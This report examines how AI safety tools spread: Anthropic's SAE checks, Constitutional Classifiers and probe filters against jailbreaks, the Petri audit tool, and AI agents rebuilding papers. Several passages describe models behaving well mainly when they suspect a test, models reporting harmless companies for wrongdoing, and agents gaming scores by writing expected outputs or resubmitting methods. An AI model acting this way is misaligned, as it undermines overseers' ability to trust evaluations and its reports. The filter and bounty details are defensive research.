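Anthropic offers the clearest example of developer uptake. Its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes how researchers used SAE features before release to see what training had changed inside the model, alongside behavioural tests with tools such as Petri. Features related to fake or suspicious situations had become stronger, which suggested that the model was getting better at recognising tests. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so part of its good behaviour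 may have depended on suspecting that it was being tested.

Defenders of SAEs recommend this kind of open-ended investigation, in which nobody had to know in advance which features would change. For the narrower job of monitoring prompts, Smith and colleagues expected linear probes to be practical and to need little compute.

Anthropic had its own code for SAEs, as it did for Constitutional AI, so public code releases can't explain why it used them. Outsiders couldn't use SAELens or circuit-tracer to repeat the check on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because both tools need access to a model's activations and Anthropic does not release Claude's weights.

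## Constitutional Classifiers and Petri: one laboratory's closed and open tools

Anthropic's interpretability methods started as papers and gained public code later, so it is hard to separate the effect of the code from other changes over the same months. The contrast is sharper between the Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic has described only in papers and reports, and Petri, which it released as working code from the start. Since both come from one company, differences in reputation and resources can't explain why one might spread further than the other. But they do very different jobs, which complicates the comparison.

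### How the classifiers work

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past a model's refusals on most questions in a dangerous subject. They reasoned that a beginner trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to a long series of questions, so one leaked answer matters much less than a method that keeps working.

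The classifiers are separate language models that watch the conversation. Like Constitutional AI, they start from written rules.

1. Researchers list the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes obtaining restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household products.
2. A model trained only to be helpful writes questions and answers for each category, and another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
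3. Programs translate and reword these examples and add simulated jailbreaks, to give the classifiers more variety to learn from.
4. Researchers fine-tune two models on the results, together with a large pool of harmless text. One model judges the user's message, and the other judges Claude's answer.

The answer classifier has to decide early, because Claude's answers appear a few words at a time. At each token it gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once a score passes a threshold. During training, the score that counts at token t is:

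p = (1 − ω)sₜ + ω max(s₁, …, sₜ)

Here sₜ is the classifier's score at that token, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At the start each token counts separately, which keeps training stable. By the end only the highest score so far counts. This matches real use, where later harmless words can't undo a decision to stop. If three tokens score 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the answer stops at the second token, and the third counts as 0.7.

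### Strong protection first, practical protection later

The best-known result comes from a test of a prototype, in which Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours in total on serious attempts. None of the jailbreaks they reported got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

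Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. It covered only chemical weapons, and they tested it with automated jailbreak attempts instead of a bounty. According to Anthropic, the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points (19 of 5,000 sampled conversations), and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

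Most of that extra computation came from reading, because a classifier had to process all the text a second time, and an average request contained about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. The number of refusals depends heavily on how much the rules cover. With the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

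Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, four months after the paper. At first they covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), and vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the classifiers, but it could not rule this out, and it wanted practice using them before it was certain they were needed.

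The 2025 paper reports no universal jailbreak in early testing, but Anthropic's later summary mentions one found through a bounty programme. The two accounts may refer to different rounds of testing.

### The cheaper version of 2026

The original classifiers judged questions and answers separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with one "exchange" classifier that reads each answer alongside the question. The new classifier worked better but used 50% more compute than the old pair, so they looked for ways to use it less often.

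Their solution was a linear probe, a simple type of classifier that had beaten sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful prompts. It reads activations that Claude computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

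The probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a combined score of −0.25. If the threshold were 0, the classifier's score would outweigh the probe's and the user would get an answer. The combined score works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

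Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of the test questions.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
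| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving is the firmest result. Anthropic estimates that the final design would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Compared with the older design in the table, the rate fell by about a third, and the final design refuses slightly more often than the two before it. The gain in protection is also uncertain because the counts are small. At the older design's rate, testers would find about four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

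The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which normally means scoring real conversations without acting on the scores. It is weak evidence about filters with a wider scope. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, it warned that it had tuned them cautiously and that they would sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeated the warning in September, although false alarms had become less common. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards for vetted users.

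### Similar filters at other companies

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also screen their traffic in stages. *Exstill* (2026) compares the three companies' systems. In Google's system, a probe passes about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the pair does better than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. At OpenAI, small, fast classifiers determine what the slower Safety Reasoner examines.

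The resemblance doesn't show that either company copied Anthropic. OpenAI researchers had trained a moderation filter partly on synthetic examples by 2023, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites probe research by Anthropic staff and several other groups, and traces the idea of putting a filter that needs little computation before one that needs more to a 2001 paper on recognising objects in images. Anthropic may also have drawn on other companies' ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier two-stage filter at OpenAI, whose first stage checks whether a conversation concerns biology, while the first stage of their own filter looks for signs of a jailbreak. The companies had the same problem, a shared literature and similar pressure to keep costs down, so they could easily have arrived at similar designs without copying one another.

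Some safety classifiers are open, including Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023 as a downloadable model that checks both prompts and answers. Such filters are most useful to people who run an open model themselves, since no company is screening their traffic, and to researchers who need a filter to study or a baseline to beat. As with gpt-oss-safeguard, a download count would be weak evidence of who depends on Llama Guard. The three largest developers described here have built their own filters, so an open classifier probably matters most to smaller companies that could not afford to build one.

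### How Petri runs an audit

A filter acts on conversations as they happen, whereas Petri generates conversations to find out what a model might do. Testing by hand whether a model would, say, report an employer's crimes means inventing a company, writing its emails, building the software the model will use, running the test and reading the results. Anthropic designed Petri to automate most of this.

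1. The researcher describes a scenario in ordinary English. For example, the model under test works for a company and finds evidence of fraud while summarising documents.
2. An auditor model plans the test. It writes the background instructions, makes up the documents and decides which tools the tested model will appear to have, such as email.
3. The auditor plays the user and supplies the results whenever the tested model uses a tool. It can change its approach in response to what the model does, or rewind the conversation and try something else.
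4. A judge model reads the finished transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy.
5. The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts and revises the scenario.

Petri can run many scenarios at once. In a first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5.

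Petri makes it easy to change one detail of the fraud scenario at a time and see how models respond. Models were much less likely to report wrongdoing when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, and somewhat less likely when the company's leaders were not involved. But some models tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggests they were responding more to the pattern of the story than to any actual harm.

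### Who uses Petri

Anthropic has included Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but Petri is apparently not the company's main auditing tool. Anthropic was already using similar auditing agents for Claude 4, months before it released Petri. In the contents list of one later system card, "External comparisons with Petri" is a single entry in a long section on an "automated behavioral audit".

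Anthropic's internal audit works much like Petri but gives the auditor more resources. The card for Claude Mythos Preview mentions tools connected to real computing environments and a reference library. Anthropic therefore seems to use Petri mainly to compare Claude with other companies' models, where a test that anyone can repeat is more convincing than a private one. Petri's current role is less clear, because the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still includes the internal audit but has no heading for Petri in its contents list.

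The best-documented user outside Anthropic is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It used an early version of Petri to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic reports that Petri later became a major part of how the institute checks whether models would sabotage AI research. The other early users Anthropic named were its own research fellows and the scholars at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Those two groups are weaker evidence of outside demand because Petri came out of the fellowship and MATS programmes.

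The institute had access to Petri before its public release, so the release can't explain the institute's first use of it, though having the code presumably helped. Anthropic hoped that other AI developers would adopt Petri, but none of these early users is a company testing its own models.

### Whether the scores are valid

Petri's scores are hard to interpret on their own because they depend on the mix of scenarios. Suppose 10 scenarios out of 100 give a model a reason to lie, and it lies in half of them. If each lie scores 1 and everything else scores 0, its average deception score is 0.05. With 50 such scenarios, the same model would score 0.25. In its notes on *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic therefore advises using the scores to compare models, not to estimate how often a model misbehaves in real life.

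Comparisons can also be unfair if the auditor or judge favours models like itself. For version 2.0, Anthropic used one auditor of its own and one from OpenAI, with judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It ran 181 scenarios with each auditor and had every judge score every transcript, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored about equally well. This result is more reassuring than that of the first trial, in which Anthropic's tool ranked Anthropic's newest model first.

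The more serious doubt is whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic rewrote the scenarios to make them more realistic and added a filter that makes the auditor redo any implausible message before the tested model sees it. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested.

Misbehaviour stayed at about the same level for most models after these changes. It should have risen if the models had been behaving well only because they recognised the test, so the result is mildly encouraging. However, the measure of test awareness counts only suspicions that a model puts into words. Greater realism also meant that temptations appeared later and among duller material, and some models missed them. A lower misbehaviour score could therefore mean that a model overlooked a temptation rather than resisted it.

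Outside testers ran into the same difficulty with Claude Mythos Preview. They never saw it compromise safety research in their unprompted tests, but in 12% of them it mentioned that it might be in a test. In one experiment, they asked it to tell real work from imitations, and it was right 78% of the time. They concluded that the lack of observed compromises should be interpreted cautiously. These results show how hard it is to build a simulation that a capable model will take for real work, though they don't measure Petri's own accuracy.

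Anthropic calls its first Petri results "both very provisional and extremely valuable", which seems about right. A transcript in which a model lies to its user is worth investigating whatever the average score, but a low average is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Why one is closed and the other open

Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details of the classifiers "to preserve system security". Someone with a working copy could test ways round it as often as they liked without Anthropic noticing. But the paper includes a complete sample constitution, the training formula and a list of easily missed tips for reproducing the work, and Anthropic explained the system's structure to the people it paid to break it.

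Releasing the classifiers would also mean giving away the weights of a commercial product, because they are fine-tuned Claude models. The 2026 probe reads Claude's internal activations and would be useless to anyone without access to them. Anthropic could still release the training code, which others could apply to an open model.

Competition is another plausible motive for the omissions, though Anthropic does not cite it. When it announced the protections for Opus 4, Anthropic said it hoped its report would help other companies build something similar. It published so much of the general approach that it probably does not consider it a trade secret, but it might still want to protect the data and engineering that make its own version cheap.

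Anthropic argues for opening Petri on the grounds that no single organisation can find all the ways a model might fail, and it asks users to contribute scenarios and better measures. When it handed Petri to Meridian Labs in 2026, it gave credibility as the reason, since people are more likely to trust a comparison of rival models if none of the models' developers controls the test. The handover announcement also introduced version 3, which has an add-on for testing a model with the instructions and software it would have in real use.

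Releasing an audit tool openly also has drawbacks. Another developer could train a model on the public scenarios so that it scores well without behaving better elsewhere. Petri's ready-made scenarios could become a standard simply because they are the easiest to run, as EasyEdit's lenient test did in model editing. Anthropic partly protects itself against both problems by keeping a second, private audit, but outsiders have to take that audit's results on trust.

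### Adoption by the inventors

As with Constitutional AI, Anthropic had its own code for both techniques, so its use of them is poor evidence about whether releasing code helps a technique spread. It is better evidence that the techniques work, but still limited, because a company may prefer its own inventions out of familiarity, pride or a desire for publicity.

The cost of keeping a technique in use is more informative. The first practical classifiers added nearly a quarter to computing costs in testing and refused some legitimate customers, and Cunningham and colleagues say this limited how widely Anthropic could deploy them. Anthropic spent another year making them cheaper instead of dropping them. It evidently thought they worked, or at least that its safety commitments required something like them. Petri costs far less because it runs only when somebody wants an assessment, so Anthropic's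 continued use of it is a weaker endorsement.

The same difference affects uptake outside Anthropic. Anyone who can pay for access to a model can audit it with Petri, and they lose only a few hours if the audit goes poorly. A filter is useful mainly to organisations that serve a model to the public, which have to run it on every message, take responsibility for its mistakes and keep up with people trying to defeat it. Petri would probably have more outside users than the classifiers even if Anthropic had released both in the same way.

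A fairer test of whether releasing code helps a technique spread would compare Petri with a similar audit published without code. Anthropic's internal audit is close to that. Outsiders can read about its methods and results in the system cards, but of the two, they can install and run only Petri.

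## Rebuilding a method from its paper: people and AI agents

Anthropic's internal audit comes without code, but how much this hinders outsiders depends on how hard the code would be to recreate. Until recently, the only way to find out was for a person to try recreating it from the paper. AI agents, models that can write and run programs on their own for hours, can now do much of this work.

### One researcher and 255 papers

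Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, analysed his own attempts to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He never looked at the authors' code. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He allowed some leeway on large numbers, so a method described as 700 times faster could pass if his version was 300 times faster. By that standard he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%.

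Raff contacted authors about 50 of the 255 papers he tried to reproduce. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85%), but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. He succeeded with only 46% of these 50 papers, against 68% of the other 205, so he probably asked mostly about papers that were giving him trouble. The 85% is therefore not directly comparable with his overall rate of 63.5%. A reply seems to have helped a great deal with those difficult papers, although authors who answer email may also write clearer papers.

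Ten of the 26 features that Raff recorded for each paper were related to success. The strongest was readability, which he measured by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a complete implementation. He reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. This measure is nearly circular, since people reread a paper when the implementation isn't going well. Other features are easier to interpret. Raff did better with papers that stated their settings and had more tables, and worse with papers that had more equations per page. He also did better with papers that had either detailed pseudocode or none, and worse with those that gave a terse list of steps. He suspected that readers of such lists have to keep going back to other parts of the paper.

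Whether the authors had released code made no significant difference to Raff's success in rebuilding methods from their papers. Raff never used the code, so this result suggests that authors who release code describe their methods about as well as authors who don't. It doesn't measure how useful the code is.

The 63.5% depends heavily on one person's skills, interests and patience. Raff's longest attempt took four and a half years, on and off. Many of his other attempts were for his own software library and included well-known algorithms that lecture notes also explained, which probably raised his success rate. He never reproduced a paper that needed a cluster of computers, though he had access to one, which seriously limits how well his results apply to large language models. He did unusually well with papers that needed a graphics processor (GPU), perhaps because shared libraries such as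 PyTorch had made GPUs easy to use. If so, a good library makes it easier to rebuild even methods published without code.

### How PaperBench scores an agent

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, sets AI agents a similar task. It uses 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, including one on DPO and toxic output.

1. The agent receives a paper, along with the authors' clarifications of points that the text leaves unclear. It may browse the web but may not use the authors' code or anyone else's reproduction.
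2. It writes the software from scratch, with a script that runs the experiments.
3. The script runs on a fresh machine, which makes it easier to tell real results from numbers that the agent simply typed in.
4. Another model marks the work against a checklist written with one of the paper's authors. The 20 checklists contain 8,316 items, which cover whether the right code exists, whether it ran and whether the results match.

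The score is a weighted average. Suppose one experiment counts three times as much as another, and an agent meets half the requirements for the first and all of those for the second. Its score is (3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) / 4, or 62.5%. An agent can therefore earn substantial credit without matching the paper's main result.

The best agent in the main test, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. Most of the models stopped early, treating the task as finished or impossible to continue. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, which rose to 24.4% when Starace and colleagues made it work for the full time allowed. People with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The human figure uses the best of three attempts at each paper, so it somewhat overstates how well people typically did. But the people kept improving, while o1 made most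 of its progress in the first hour.

### Code that looks right

*Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) presents PaperCoder, a system that first plans the files and their dependency order, then works out what each file must do, and then writes the code.

PaperCoder scored 45.1% with one model and 51.1% with another on a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades only the code. The 45% measures how well it met the coding requirements, not the share of papers it reproduced, though Hicsonmez and colleagues describe it as an overall replication rate. On ten papers where the code also had to run and match the results, PaperCoder scored 28.5%. Starace and colleagues had already found that scores on the code-only version correlated only weakly with scores on the full test.

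Partial code can still save a lot of work. Seo and colleagues showed PaperCoder's output to researchers who had written the original papers, and 92% thought it would make reproduction easier than starting from scratch. The team also ran five programs by hand and had to change only 0.81% of the lines. Many of the mistakes were in data preparation, which papers often describe poorly.

In another check of five programs, four reproduced the published results at least in part, and the fifth failed because of its loss function. A loss function may be only a line or two of code, but an error in it trains the model to do something else. Seo and colleagues chose their main set of 90 papers partly because the authors' own code was short and well rated, so messier methods might be harder to rebuild.

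### Scores in 2026

The 2025 scores are now far out of date. The software vendor MindStudio reports newer PaperBench scores from a table published by Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

| | Year | PaperBench score |
|---|---|---|
| o1, made to use all its time | 2025 | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 90.5% |
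| Qwen3.8-Max | 2026 | 93.0% |

Small differences between the 2026 models may come from how each agent was set up. Newer models may also have learned from the original code, which is online for almost all the papers. But Starace and colleagues found that this code was often incomplete or had bugs, so memory alone would probably not produce a score of 93%, and most of the improvement is likely to be real.

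Agents do much worse on a newer, broader test. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten advanced agents on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best agent scored 59.1% for partial progress but fully reproduced only 13 tasks, and 71 tasks were not fully reproduced by any agent. Agents often built and ran a plausible model, but they did worst at checking whether it supported the paper's claim.

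In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to direct a larger coding agent. They removed a results figure from a paper, then gave the pair an hour and part of one GPU to recreate it. The trained model, Faraday, beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from a field it had not trained on. According to Falck and colleagues, it was better at building the mechanism described in the paper, whereas other agents might write the expected output into the program or take shortcuts that made their results look better. Some of the remaining difficulty therefore seems to come from scientific judgement, not programming.

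### Agents that look for a method that works

Someone who wants a less sycophantic model may not care whether the training matches a particular paper, as long as it works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this more open task to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The study covered ten measurable failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, in open models with 2 to 7 billion weights.

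Four agents surveyed the literature and wrote published methods as short recipes, with the loss formulas and settings. Five others then worked in parallel on one failure for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, wrote the code, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score, then tried again. A separate program checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.

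The score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closes:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a score of 1.0. To combine several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean, which drops sharply if a method does poorly on any one of them. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40%.

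For all ten failures, the top method did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always did better than the untrained model in Petri audits. The check for side effects was fairly loose. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the test was too small to rule out chance.

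Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop each idea. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of work on average. But the researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human figure is used. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and six human proposals closed 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

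The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting hardware. Five agents working for 48 hours on 150 methods would average 1.6 agent-hours per method, which would cost less than $7. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, an earlier study, gives a figure of $22 an hour, including the cost of training the models. Even at that rate, each method would cost about $35. These were small experiments, but the price would deter few research teams.

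### Nearly matching Anthropic's own training

Chen's team then tried the approach on a model closer to a real product, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally applies. An agent based on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to reduce all ten failures at once, as measured by Petri. It could create training data but could not invent new training methods.

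In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 solutions. The best solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best solution used about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets, while the open Tülu 3 model used roughly 300,000 preference pairs.

The comparison favours the agent because it was trying to do well on the same kind of audit that supplied the final score. Anthropic's full training must also address problems beyond the ten failures, such as political bias. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Still, the trial suggests that a developer could get much of the measurable benefit of a safety technique without anyone else's training code.

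### What would still be scarce

If an agent can rebuild a method for tens of dollars, missing code should seldom stop a research team from trying it. Less would change for large companies. Packaging may also change. Anthropic released the code that runs its automated researchers, so people could install that one program and use it to rebuild many methods.

A clear description would matter more than before. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from an experiment on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each figure comes from a single run, but the results hint that the written recipes helped more than being able to search for code. Authors' answers would still be valuable, because PaperBench supplies clarifications in advance, so even a score of 93% depends on help that a published paper may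 not provide.

Agents also can't rebuild a method without the data or access it requires, so they would be unable to reproduce the part of the Constitutional Classifiers that reads Claude's activations. Large experiments would still need a lot of computing power. But withholding code for security reasons would offer less protection. Seo and colleagues warn that systems like theirs could rebuild jailbreak methods whose developers deliberately kept the code private.

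Trustworthy tests may become the scarcest resource. An agent that produces 150 methods in two days needs a test to tell which ones work, but it may learn to exploit that test. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The post *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, about similar work at Arcadia Impact, describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred dense code changes, from which researchers often drew wrong conclusions.

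Benchmarks exist for sycophancy and jailbreaks, but much alignment research is harder to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents could produce convincing research of this kind with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe model. Easier rebuilding would increase this risk if plausible methods accumulated faster than people could check them.

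### Familiar methods and silent differences

Agents may also make popular methods even more popular. In Chen's study, 98% of the proposals for reducing sycophancy used one existing technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. If agents everywhere choose the methods they have read most about, a method's early lead in papers and code could last long after the code has stopped saving much work.

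The rules of the experiment probably contributed, though. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, which left the model's own answers as an obvious source of training data. The limit of 30 minutes on one chip also favours DPO over kinds of reinforcement learning that need more compute. The agents did change methods when the evidence was clear. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they moved from ordinary fine-tuning to preference training once preference training scored better. When Chen and colleagues accepted only unusual proposals, scores on the agents' own benchmarks were as good or better, but the Petri results improved for power seeking and worsened for sycophancy.

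A rebuilt method may also differ from the original without anyone noticing. Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that some details appear only in the code and that papers and code often disagree, as they did for ROME. An agent could follow such a paper perfectly and still build something the authors never tested. It could also fill a gap with a reasonable guess and report success. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) therefore requires the agent to record evidence for each result separately and run checks before marking that result as matched, rather than accepting the agent's closing message as proof.

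Chen and colleagues used a second program to compare each method's code with its written description. It rejected any method whose code did something materially different or whose description left out an important detail. A check like this might have caught the mismatch in ROME before publication. But it can't show that a rebuilt method behaves like someone else's original. That requires a comparison with the original's code or detailed outputs, so authors would still have a reason to release code even if nobody needed it to get started.

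## Statistics on code release and uptake across many papers

Even among well-known papers on language model safety, fewer than half of those that don't introduce a benchmark have public code. *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, by Junjie Chu and colleagues, examined papers on jailbreaks, hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact) and prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions). It compared 31 papers from November 2022 to November 2024 that introduced a benchmark with 382 others from four reading lists on GitHub. Public repositories existed for 87% of the benchmarks and 44% of the other papers.

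### Running 31 safety benchmarks

Two doctoral researchers separately tried to run each benchmark's example scripts by following its instructions. They allowed four hours for setup and repairs, and the team kept the better of the two results. The work took more than 220 hours.

| Result | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 (39%) |
| Ran after changes | 9 (29%) |
| Did not run | 3 (10%) |
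| No public code | 7 (23%) |

Of the 31 benchmarks, 12 (39%) ran as published, which is half of the 24 that had code. The most common faults were mismatched library versions and file paths that did not exist. Getting a script to finish took about two hours on average. Chu and colleagues surveyed 42 safety researchers, and 32 said they would spend less than two hours finding out whether a repository was usable, so many of them would probably give up on an average one.

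Repairs can also make results harder to compare. Of the 27 benchmark repositories, 21 used OpenAI's Python library, which changed its commands in version 1.0. Six of the 21 had problems with library versions or outdated commands. One tester rewrote the commands using OpenAI's guide, while the other wrote code to translate them or altered the library itself. Both approaches worked, but two papers that report scores on the same benchmark could have run different programs if their repairs differed.

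### Runnable code, prominent authors and citations

Chu and colleagues measured uptake mainly by citations per day since release, excluding self-citations. Benchmarks with runnable code were cited significantly more often than those with no code (p = 0.004). Benchmarks whose code ran without changes were also cited more often than those with no code (p = 0.005), while those whose code needed repairs did not differ significantly from those with no code.

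This result gives only limited support for good packaging. The group with no code had at most seven papers. The tests also found no significant difference between code that ran and code that did not, or between code that ran immediately and code that needed repairs, so they don't show that fixing a broken repository brings more citations. The team ran only the benchmarks, and because other researchers have to run a benchmark to use it, working code may matter more there than for the other 382 papers.

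Papers with more prominent authors also tended to receive more citations. Chu and colleagues measured prominence by the highest h-index on each team. An author with an h-index of 40 has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each. The correlation between a team's highest h-index and its paper's citations per day was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. Automated measures of code quality, such as how well a program follows standard style, had no significant correlation with citations.

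The test of runnable code did not control for author prominence, so the runnable benchmarks may have had more citations because better-known people wrote them. Chu and colleagues considered 31 papers too few for a reliable regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. They report two regressions as exploratory, but neither includes whether the code ran. One links a higher author h-index to many more citations for a paper, but a higher author citation count to fewer. These results probably conflict because the two measures overlap too much for a small sample to separate their effects.

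Two further results count against the simple explanation that code brings readers. Benchmarks came with code about twice as often as the other papers, but they were not cited significantly more, and their average was lower (about 31 citations, compared with 48). They did tend to have more GitHub stars. For 12 benchmarks, the code came out before the paper, and for 11 of these the number of stars surged when the paper appeared, which suggests that the paper drew people to the code.

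### Papers with code at five large conferences

Hicsonmez and colleagues had far more data, covering 55,377 papers from 2021 to 2025 at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and the computer-vision conferences CVPR and ICCV. A language model picked the link most likely to lead to each paper's code, then inspected the repository. Papers with code averaged more than twice as many citations as papers without it.

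The team also reports that code sharing fell markedly in 2025 at all five conferences. The shares below come from its counts. ICCV takes place every two years, so its earlier figures are for 2023.

| | Any code, 2024 | Any code, 2025 | Training code, 2024 | Training code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46% | 44% | 43% | 39% |
| ICCV | 48% | 41% | 46% | 35% |
| ICLR | 53% | 53% | 49% | 47% |
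| ICML | 44% | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| NeurIPS | 51% | 49% | 47% | 36% |

The share of papers with any code barely changed at ICLR and ICML, but the share with training code fell at every conference. For safety techniques that alter a model, the drop in training code matters more. Some of the drop may be temporary. The team's program could not download 2,067 of the repositories it identified for NeurIPS 2025, compared with 858 the year before, and some authors may not have posted their code yet.

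These shares depend heavily on what counts as code. In an earlier study of machine learning, robotics and control conferences, Zhou and colleagues found code for more than 60% of NeurIPS papers from 2019 to 2021. Hicsonmez and colleagues' counts give 38% for NeurIPS 2021. Zhou and colleagues generally counted a link as code, whereas Hicsonmez and colleagues checked what was in the repository.

Hicsonmez and colleagues also counted how often one repository acknowledges another, which usually means that it borrows or adapts the other's code. This is better evidence of use than a citation. The most acknowledged fifth of repositories received 81.5% of all acknowledgements. This concentration could come from convenient toolkits, a few methods that work much better than the rest, or early popularity attracting more users. Many of the most acknowledged repositories are for large general-purpose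 models that come with weights but not always with training code.

Earlier studies found the same link between code and citations. Zhou and colleagues compared NeurIPS papers published in the same year and found that papers with code had a median citation count at least as high as those without, but they did not control for who wrote the papers. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* found a similar link among papers that Raff had tried to reproduce himself.

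Raff's data come unusually close to what is needed because they include both packaging and a test of whether a paper's claims hold up. But a method can pass this test without being useful in practice. For example, a safety filter could reproduce its published score and still fail against a new jailbreak.

### How code can appear to help when it does nothing

Suppose 100 papers come from prominent teams and 100 from little-known ones. Every paper from a prominent team gets 60 citations and every other paper gets 10, whether or not it has code. The prominent teams release code with 80 of their papers, and the little-known teams with 20 of theirs.

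| | Prominent teams | Little-known teams | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| With code | 80 papers, 60 citations each | 20 papers, 10 citations each | 50 |
| Without code | 20 papers, 60 citations each | 80 papers, 10 citations each | 20 |

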